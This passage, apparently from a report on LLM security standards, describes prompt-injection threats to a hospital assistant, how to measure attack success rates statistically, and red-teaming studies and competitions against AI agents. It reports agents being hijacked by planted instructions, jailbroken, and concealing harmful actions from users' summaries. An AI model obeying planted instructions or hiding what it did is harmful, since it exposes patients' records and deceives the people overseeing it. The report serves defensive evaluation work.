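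The guidance is weaker in its worked example, a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the example lists is that the company replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would be far worse, and a saboteur would try to cause one. The three success measures cover downtime, maintenance cost and equipment effectiveness, so the system could meet all three while being easy to attack. A plant that copied the example would still need a threat model.

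### Public administration and unapproved tools

An attack on a government office can do serious harm without causing a physical accident. If an attacker tampers with an assistant that sorts benefit claims, thousands of people may lose money they live on, and they cannot apply elsewhere. The attacker may also be a claimant who hides instructions in an application to get it approved.

US federal agencies must follow NIST's control catalogue, and EU central governments fall under NIS2 and data-protection law. AI guidance has tended to arrive late. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many were already using them for drafting and correspondence. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) treats this delay as typical, because an employee can start using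 a new tool in minutes and a rule takes months or years.

The researchers searched four databases of academic literature, official advice and the texts of the frameworks for recurring AI-related causes of failure in public bodies' security governance. They kept a cause only if it was specific to AI, relevant to the public sector and traceable to an institutional mechanism. They then rated how well five frameworks cover each of the ten remaining causes: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 (on information security), ISO/IEC 42001, and COBIT, a framework for governing IT. "Full" means explicit controls or accountability structures, "partial" means general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt, and "none" means no relevant provision.

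| Cause of failure | What goes wrong | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed asymmetry | Staff adopt AI faster than rules change | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Governance vacuum | No unit is responsible for staff use of AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No AI procurement policy | Buyers never ask about training data or robustness | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Capacity overload | Security teams are too small for the new workload | 0 | 1 | 4 |
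| Alert fatigue | Analysts miss real threats among false alarms | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Supply-chain exposure | A breach at the vendor reaches all its clients | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Unapproved AI tools | Data goes to services nobody has checked | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Data sovereignty | Citizens' data leaves the permitted jurisdiction | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Opaque decisions | Nobody can explain or challenge a result | 2 | 0 | 3 |
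| Low AI literacy | Staff don't recognise the risks | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Only 6 of the 50 ratings are "full". The researchers present the typology as a starting point and have not yet tested it with interviews or case studies. The ratings are their own judgement, and some are shaky. They write that none of the five frameworks addresses the governance vacuum, but their table gives each one partial credit for it. They justify rating NIST's AI framework "full" on opaque decisions by citing its "Explain" function, which doesn't exist.

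The result for unapproved tools, which Salahuddin and colleagues call *shadow AI*, is more useful. "None" is a little harsh, because ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on acceptable use and web filtering that an organisation could extend to chatbots. But none of the five calls for a register of approved AI tools or a way to detect unapproved ones. The researchers cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. UpGuard sells products for managing such risks and surveyed workers in general, not government staff specifically, but the figures suggest that the problem is common everywhere.

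Unapproved tools can bypass controls that work on the approved system. Suppose a doctor finds the hospital's assistant slow and opens the referral letter with an AI agent in a web browser. If the letter contains planted instructions, they reach an agent that may have access to the doctor's mailbox. The restricted lookup tool and the fixed address list offer no protection because the agent uses neither. The agent is also missing from the hospital's data-flow diagram.

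A general framework would also miss a public body's need for an appeals process that works. Salahuddin and colleagues note that officials designed existing appeals before algorithms influenced decisions. An official who reviews a refused claim should be able to see every text the assistant read, including text that other people submitted. That record helps the claimant and may be the only way to discover that an attacker tampered with the case.

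### One common standard or several

| Sector | Worst credible harm | Main binding rules | Guidance on AI | What a general framework would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A patient dies after a draft omits a fact | GDPR or HIPAA, NIS2, device law if it applies | FDA draft for device makers | A test for clinically dangerous omissions |
| Finance | Mass fraudulent payments, or many firms failing together | DORA in the EU, existing financial rules in the US | Treasury framework, MAS guidelines from 2027 | Checks on the mandates of customers' agents |
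| Industrial control and energy | Death, destroyed equipment or a blackout | NERC standards, NIS2 | CISA's principles | One-way data flow and manual operation |
| Public administration | Wrongful decisions or leaks affecting people who cannot opt out | NIST's catalogue for US agencies, NIS2 | Scattered national advice | A register of approved tools, and appeals that show what the AI read |

One reason for sectors to share a common standard is that the same few companies sell models to hospitals, banks and ministries, and an attack that works on a model in one sector will probably work on it in another. With four separate standards, a supplier would answer four sets of questions about one product and might describe the same weakness in four ways. A hospital could learn little from a bank's test results if the two sectors defined a successful attack differently. Separate standards would also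 need four committees with expertise in LLM security, and even one such committee has worked slowly.

Supporters of separate standards can point to cases where a common rule would be wrong. Disconnecting a system when an attack is detected is sound practice in an office, but it may kill people in an industrial plant. Regulators' powers also differ by sector. DORA gives financial supervisors direct oversight of critical suppliers, which no voluntary AI standard could do, and Parliament or Congress is more likely to grant such power one sector at a time. Bank examiners and medical-device assessors also need different evidence, and a document written to suit both may be too vague to help either.

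Still, the best sector documents already build on general ones. The Treasury adapted NIST's framework, and CISA refers plant operators to ETSI. Similarly, in EU law, NIS2 sets the general duties for essential sectors, and DORA takes precedence over the matching parts for financial firms. Even the typology of public-sector failures supports a common standard more than intended. If all five frameworks neglect unapproved tools, which workers everywhere use, a rule written only for ministries would leave hospitals and banks with the same gap.

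A common standard with sector additions is therefore the better design, provided the requirements are divided correctly between them. The common part should contain the requirements that follow from how LLMs work, such as separate identities for agents, logs of prompt changes, notice of a new model version, and a shared way to describe attacks. Requirements that depend on the consequences of an attack belong in the sector additions, including the harm to test for, the safe state to fall back to, and the regulator to inform. Where a sector rule overrides a common one, the addition should name the rule it replaces, so that a supplier working across sectors can see the conflict before an incident exposes it.

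### What the hospital must add

The hospital should start by writing down the assistant's intended purpose: it drafts replies to referral letters for a doctor to check, and it does not rank urgency or recommend treatment. This statement supports the decision that the assistant is not a medical device, and staff can check new requests against it. If a department later wants the assistant to suggest a drug, the hospital has to decide again whether device law applies before anyone changes the system prompt.

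Clinicians should then list the facts that a reply must never omit, such as allergies, current medicines and warning signs. Ordinary software can supply some of these instead of the model. For example, it can copy allergies from the patient's record into a fixed box on every reply, where no planted instruction can remove them. This misses any allergy that appears only in the incoming letter, so the doctor still has to read the letter. Staff should also judge urgency from the letter, never from the draft.

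The contract with the supplier has to satisfy patient-data law. The hospital already needs terms on model changes and incidents, and it can borrow two more from finance: one that makes the model's version part of the agreed service, and one that requires a plan for moving to another supplier. A single hospital may not have the bargaining power that DORA gives a bank, but several hospitals buying together might.

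The hospital should adopt the power stations' habit of practising without the machine. Late replies can harm patients too, so a hospital that has forgotten how to answer referrals by hand will hesitate to switch off an assistant it suspects. Working manually one morning a month would maintain the skill and show how many staff the fallback needs.

The last addition covers AI tools that the hospital did not choose. The hospital needs a list of approved tools, a rule against putting patient data into any others, and a way to detect on its network when staff break that rule. If it blocks a popular chatbot, staff may just write the letters on their personal phones, where the hospital cannot detect it. The hospital should ask doctors and clerks which tools they use and why, promise not to punish honest answers, and then either approve each tool or provide a safe one that does the same job.

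## Turning requirements into measurements

Under Principle 9 of EN 304 223, operators must test a system before deploying it, with support from developers, so the hospital must test its assistant before using it on real letters. Developers must test whatever they release as part of a security assessment. ETSI also requires both to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the hospital cannot rely on its supplier's results alone. Developers should share their findings with operators and check that a model's outputs do not let people reverse-engineer its non-public parts or gain unintended influence over the system. None of these provisions specifies a metric, a sample size or a pass mark.

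Suppose two testers examine the assistant. One sends 20 hostile letters once each, counts an attack as successful only if another patient's details appear in the draft, finds none and passes the system. The other sends 200 letters five times each and counts every request the model makes for a wrong record, including requests that the lookup tool refuses. This tester counts 31 and fails the system. Both have followed the standard. To reach the same verdict, they would have to agree in advance on

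- the attacker's goal, and the event that counts as reaching it
- what the attacker knows, and how many attempts the attacker gets
- the collection of attacks to draw from
- the exact version and settings of the system
- the number of letters, and of runs per letter
- who or what scores the results
- the threshold, and how sure the hospital must be that the true rate is below it.

The hospital's threat model supplies the first two items. The hospital has to work out the rest itself.

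### What to count

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Each goal needs its own rate, because an assistant that never leaks a record may still leave out an allergy. Measuring the rate at several points on the attack path also helps. If the model generates a request for a wrong record in 10% of runs and the lookup tool blocks every request, the rate for the whole system is zero. The 10% is still worth reporting because it shows how much the hospital depends on that one tool.

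An attacker with several attempts needs only one success, which is why a 1% chance per letter became about 63% over a hundred letters in the threat model. That figure comes from the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, for $k$ attempts with a chance $p$ each, which assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. A letter that failed yesterday will probably fail again today, because the text and the model are the same. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but someone who picks a wording at random and sends it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. An attacker who reads the replies and improves the wording can do better than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises from one letter to the next. The hospital should therefore use the formula only for rough planning and measure success over repeated attempts directly, with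 a tester who adapts to the replies.

Testers who run each letter several times also have to choose how to combine the results. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, notes that this choice changes what the test measures. With a majority vote, a letter that works in two of five runs counts as harmless, although an attacker would need only two or three tries on average. A security test should count a letter as successful if it works in any of the five runs.

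An assistant that refuses every letter has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The hospital therefore also has to measure *task success*, the share of letters that get a usable draft. It needs this figure for ordinary letters, with and without the safeguards switched on, and for hostile letters. The figure for hostile letters matters because such a letter may concern a real patient, for instance when an attacker has used a practice's stolen email account. If a filter rejects the whole letter, nobody answers that patient's referral.

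False alarms are harmless letters that a safeguard blocks or flags. If the hospital gets 400 letters a day and a filter flags 2% of the harmless ones, staff have about eight extra letters to check by hand. At ten minutes each, that takes about 80 minutes a day. Running the safeguard also delays each draft and adds the supplier's fees for any extra model calls.

Attackers also have costs. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker pays $c/p$ per success on average. If a letter costs two euros to write and send and has a 1% success rate, each stolen record costs an average of 200 euros. That might deter a prankster, but probably not someone who wants one particular person's record.

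### What a clean test can show

Suppose 300 hostile letters all fail. The measured rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, and if attacks succeeded at that rate, an attacker with a hundred independent attempts would probably still succeed at least once.

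| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the rate per letter | Attacker's chance over 100 independent letters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99% |
| 300 | About 1% | 63% |
| 1,500 | About 0.2% | 18% |
| 6,000 | About 0.05% | 5% |

The tester who passed the system after 20 clean letters had ruled out only rates above about 14%.

Running the same letters again adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If the tester writes 30 letters and runs each ten times without a failure, the log contains 300 clean trials. But if each letter gives the same result every time, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the bound is 10%. Most systems fall between this case and full independence, so the hospital should spend its budget on more letters first and more runs second.

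The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the collection the tester drew from. If all 300 letters contain planted instructions in plain English, the result gives no bound for instructions in another language or for text inside a scanned form, and adding more letters of the same kind would not help. A careful tester would report a separate bound for each kind of attack. With 300 letters spread evenly over six kinds, each kind has 50 letters and a bound of 6%, which is higher than the single bound for all 300 but more informative.

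*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that every benchmark fixes a threat model, and that its results cannot show whether that threat model matches the harms that occur in use. It draws parallels with cryptography and medicine. Cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of their ciphers while attackers recovered keys from side channels, such as a device's power consumption. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, turned out to be less accurate on darker skin. In both fields, more tests of the usual kind would have made the results more precise without revealing these problems.

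### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

Someone has to decide whether each attack succeeded. With thousands of drafts to score, testers often use an automated judge, an LLM with written instructions for grading another model's output. Judges make two kinds of mistake. One that wrongly flags 2% of harmless drafts will report about six successes in 300 runs even if no attack worked, but a person can read six drafts and correct the count. Successes that the judge misses are harder to find, because they sit among hundreds of drafts that nobody reads. If the judge detects a share $d$ of real successes and reports none, the bound becomes

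$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

With 300 trials and a judge that detects 80% of successes, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.

The International Network advises evaluators to check a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. This works for common outcomes, but when successful attacks are rare, a random sample of fifty drafts may contain none, in which case it can't be used to estimate $d$. The hospital should add drafts in which it has deliberately placed a leak or removed an allergy, and count how many the judge detects. The judge also reads text that came from a hostile letter, so an instruction planted in the letter could affect the grade.

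Human checks have caught errors that automated scoring missed. The US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether several LLMs steered homebuyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual audits were essential for finding invented output and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had not caught. It also warns that the company behind a judge model may withdraw the model, which would break the test.

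Ordinary code is a better way to grade drafts when it can check the requirement. The hospital can run its tests on invented patients with unique names and numbers, and a simple program can search each draft for names or numbers that should not be there. The program would miss a leak that described a patient without giving either. Code is much worse at detecting omissions. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, a search for "penicillin" would accept a draft stating that the patient has no penicillin allergy, so clinicians have to grade at least part of that test themselves.

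Contamination can also distort results, because a model that saw a public set of attacks in its training data may resist those attacks and fail against new ones. One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so the hospital won't learn much about hostile letters from its results.

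The hospital can also contaminate its own test. If staff adjust a filter until it stops all 300 letters, those letters no longer show how the filter handles new ones. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement, with no overlap. That would leave only 60 to 90 of the 300 letters for the final test, and if the filter stopped them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3–5%. To have 300 unseen letters for the final test, the hospital would have to write between 1,000 and 1,500. A hospital that does little tuning could keep back a larger share.

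Results also depend on the model's version and settings. Two suppliers can serve nominally the same model with different context lengths or with quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is, but outputs can vary even at zero temperature because of how a supplier groups requests on its machines. Reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate text a model generates before answering, also affects performance. The hospital should test with the settings it will use in practice and record them with the result, along with the supplier, model version, system prompt and test code version. It should also keep the full logs, because a rate is hard to check later without them.

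A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Invented patients need unique names, but a letter about "Test Patient 7" could reveal that the input is a test.

### What the official guidance on measurement covers

Of NIST's several documents on evaluating AI, the one closest to the hospital's problem covers benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test supports. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that the draft considers benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable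 and stable over time. Hostile letters are not very stable over time, because attackers change them.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a small organisation that wants independent credentials for AI agents, praises the draft for covering agents and referring to two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and CVE-Bench. But it criticises the lack of advice on using results for certification and on when to repeat a test.

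The most substantial criticism in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) concerns reliability. The researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They measured four properties besides accuracy:

- consistency between identical runs
- robustness to rewording and technical faults
- predictability, meaning whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
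- safety, meaning how serious its failures are.

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and newer models now exist, but the argument for repeated runs does not depend on these results. Two agents can both succeed on 70% of tasks, one failing on the same 30% every time and the other failing unpredictably. Engineers can investigate a fixed set of failures much more easily than unpredictable ones.

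The same holds for attacks. A single run will reveal a letter that always works, which the hospital can then study, but will usually miss one that works once in fifty runs. The Princeton researchers also found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When the key was wrong, agents that had confidently solved the task lost marks for overconfidence. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

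*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The hospital needs to know generalised accuracy, because attackers will not send the exact letters in its test. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were chosen, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly in general.

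Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*, which gives each question its own difficulty. A simple version for hostile letters would be

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that letter $i$ succeeds, $\mu$ sets the level for a typical letter, and $u_i$ is the amount by which letter $i$ differs from it. A large $\sigma$ means that a few letters work far better than the rest.

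The researchers applied such models to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In many cases the method gave more precise estimates than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%, but with different patterns of answers that the average alone would have hidden. On questions about small tables, the models answered any given question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the difficulty varied less and the answers to a single question varied more.

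The spread matters more than the average to an attacker, who will keep using the letter that works best. The hospital could use a mixed model to find such letters in its results. The method is little help if no attack succeeds, because the fitted rate then falls towards zero and the hospital is left with the bound of $3/n$. None of the three benchmarks involved an attacker, so the study provides no evidence on how well the method handles attack data.

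The draft of NIST AI 200-2 is much broader. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) opened it for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the framework designs its own assessment from Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the things the organisation wants to learn about. At the hospital, the confidentiality of records might be a Block, a hostile-letter exercise an Event, and the program that searches the drafts a Tool.

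Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests and points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. That flexibility is useful to a hospital making its own decision, but it is a drawback for a buyer comparing two suppliers, because each supplier could follow all four stages and still choose the test its product passes.

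The institutes in the International Network finished their guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and most of its advice concerns capability tests. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help with pass marks.

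| Document | Status | What it covers | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Outside its scope, though it refers to security benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published, February 2026 | Statistics for benchmark results | Outside its scope |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Published, July 2026 | Automated tests of models | Explicitly excluded, along with tests of agents |
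| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Draft, August 2026 | Designing an assessment for any AI system | The organisation chooses its own tests |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why the exclusions matter. People use the word "evals" for both benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, and red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that its evals followed official guidance even if nobody has tested the product by attacking it.

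US agencies regard red teaming as part of evaluation. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* classes it as a subset of TEVV, and NIST (2025) combined it with model tests and field tests in a pilot study. But detailed guidance on how to measure the results is missing. NIST's latest draft on evaluation, announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. To measure attacks, the hospital has to adapt advice written for benchmarks.

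### Setting the threshold

A threshold should follow from the harm the hospital is prepared to accept. If $H$ is the harm from one successful attack, $N$ the number of hostile letters in a year and $L$ the yearly loss the hospital will tolerate, the highest acceptable success rate is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{L}{N\,H}$$

Suppose a leaked record costs the hospital 50,000 euros, it expects 200 hostile letters a year, and it will accept an average loss of 20,000 euros a year. The threshold is then 20,000 / (200 × 50,000), or 0.2% of hostile letters. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the hospital needs about 1,500 trials without a leak. One leak in the 1,500 would raise the upper bound to about 0.32%, and the test would no longer show that the system meets the threshold. If the hospital changed the system to stop the letter that caused the leak, it would need a fresh set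 of letters for the next test, since the old ones had guided the repair.

The number of hostile letters is the least certain figure in the calculation, because nobody knows it in advance and it will grow if word spreads that the letters work. With 2,000 hostile letters a year, the threshold falls to 0.02% and the test needs 15,000 clean trials. Limiting what an attack can achieve then takes less work than running the test. The restricted lookup tool and the fixed address list do this in ordinary code, which engineers can check without sending thousands of letters.

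For an omitted allergy, the hospital can count injuries instead of money. The doctor's check now enters the formula, because an omission harms nobody if the doctor notices it:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{L}{N\,m\,h}$$

Here $L$ is the tolerated number of injuries a year, $m$ is the share of faulty drafts that the doctor misses, and $h$ is the chance that a missed omission injures the patient. Say the hospital tolerates one such injury in a century, expects 20 letters of this kind a year, and puts $h$ at 5%. If doctors miss one faulty draft in ten, up to 10% of the attacks may produce a faulty draft. If they miss half, the limit is 2%. A doctor who approves eighty drafts in an afternoon could miss close to half, so the hospital has to measure $m$ as well. It can do this by adding drafts with known omissions to the queue and stopping them before they go out.

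An average yearly loss can obscure rare but severe losses. Losing one record a year and losing 50 at once every fifty years give the same average, but the hospital may regard the second as much worse. The Princeton researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. The hospital could also set a separate limit on the number of records any single attack can expose, and enforce it through permissions.

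The International Network describes *preregistration*, in which evaluators agree on their approach and objectives before they collect data, as good practice. The hospital should therefore record $L$, $N$, $H$, the resulting threshold and the required number of letters before the first test. It should also decide in advance what to do with an inconclusive result. The assistant passes if the upper bound is below the threshold and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the hospital has too little evidence and should not use the assistant on real letters until it has more.

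## Testing the system and its safeguards under attack

The hospital has a threshold and knows how many clean trials it needs, but the result still depends on who writes the hostile letters. If the tester copies all 1,500 from old research papers, the assistant may resist every one and still fail against someone who spends an afternoon attacking it. Any successful attack proves a weakness, but when every attack fails, how much the test shows depends on the attackers' skill.

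### Four kinds of attack test

The table lists the main kinds of test, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Who or what attacks | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | A fixed list of attacks written in advance | Whether known attacks still work, and whether a change has made the system worse | How the system handles an attack written for it |
| Automated adaptive test | A program, usually an LLM, that reads each response and changes its next attack | How far a persistent attacker gets with a stated number of attempts | Attacks that the program cannot think of or refuses to write |
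| Expert red team | A few skilled people who know how the defences work | Weaknesses in the whole system, including ones nobody had listed | How many weaknesses are left |
| Public competition | Hundreds of people competing for prizes | How models compare when many different attackers try them | How often one organisation's own system will fail |

The order is only a rough guide, since an expert with one day may find less than a program that runs for a week. Costs tend to rise in the same order. A static test can run overnight after every change, while two large competitions offered about $170,000 and $40,000 in prizes.

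### Known attacks and new ones

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much the choice of attacks can matter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and encounters instructions planted in its data. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

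The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the same agent on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is long out of date, but the experiment still clearly shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is.

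CAISI also tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have come close to 100%, so some tasks evidently stayed hard despite repeated attempts.

An attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who repeats the same attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set three models against one another in 21 scenarios, with each model both attacking and defending. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every response. As defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never failed in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 1% of contests. Within 15 rounds, their failure rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and were still rising when the contests ended.

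More attempts alone do not explain this. In a further experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no record of them won none.

The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, just as the hospital's assistant has no memory of earlier letters. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, attackers won 31% of contests instead of 57%. The assistant cannot detect that a sender is on a fifteenth attempt, but the mail system can count letters from one address and alert someone.

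Failure rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In follow-up tests of 60 contests per defender, Opus 4.6 gave away a secret from its session 30 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 3 times. In a task with a forged claim of authority, Gemini failed 26 times and Opus never did. A hospital that chose between them by average rate could easily pick the model that is worse at the task the hospital needs. These tests are also simpler than the hospital's system, because the defenders only wrote text and had no working tools.

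The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all the requests that used fixed disguises, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successful attacks. The study is only indirect evidence about hostile letters because it tested *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get content that the model's developer forbids.

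Automated attackers miss some attacks too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they ran three times as many contests. Some models also refuse to write certain attacks that a human red team would try.

### Why a 3% success rate can break every agent

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, hosted both of the large competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one successful attack, which was close to the hospital's worst fear, someone chatting with a medical assistant got it to open and disclose another patient's records.

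The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which only about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. But every model failed on every harmful behaviour the organisers had set as a target.

The two results are consistent because there were so many attempts. Spread evenly over 22 models and 44 scenarios, 1.8 million attempts come to about 1,860 for each combination. At a 3.4% success rate, an average combination would have about 64 successes, and a combination with one-twentieth of that success rate would still have about three.

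Later attackers need far fewer attempts, because they can start from attacks that have already worked. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single query broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models.

Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Both figures are higher than 3.4% because they are rates per session, and a participant could make several attempts in one session.

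The second competition tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

All 13 models failed at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 failed in 13. Opus 4.5's failure rate was 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 failures. These were clustered, since the same number of failures spread at random would have affected about 30 scenarios. The clustering may be partly because participants chose their own targets. The hospital therefore can't learn much from the 0.5% average about whether its own task is one of the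 weak ones.

The attackers had unusual advantages because they saw the conversation before writing the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked suppliers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although attackers who can adapt over several turns might do better.

Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the competition, so the ranking calls for some caution. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and government institutes from the US and UK took part.

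More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In the competition, a model's score on a hard science test was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, and the link could easily have been chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that competitions can therefore show buyers differences that capability rankings miss.

### Attacks that the user cannot see

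In the 2026 competition, an attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a planted instruction made an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. Agents usually keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

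Because of this requirement, the published rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of such attempts passed, so it took the harmful action roughly four times as often as its published rate of 0.5%. These shares are approximate because an LLM graded the answers, using a pass mark that the researchers had not calibrated on this data.

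The rate that matters depends on when the harm occurs. The doctor reads every draft before it leaves the hospital, so an attack that is visible in the draft may do no damage. If the assistant could book appointments by itself, the damage would happen before the doctor could catch it, and the hospital would have to count every harmful action, concealed or not.

The doctor's screen shows a list of opened records beside the draft. The hospital has to take this list from the lookup tool's own log. If the model wrote the list, a planted instruction could make it conceal a record it had opened.

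### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that different companies' models share some weaknesses.

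Jain and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they replayed recorded attacks. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they were recorded on and in 12% on the other two. Those that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

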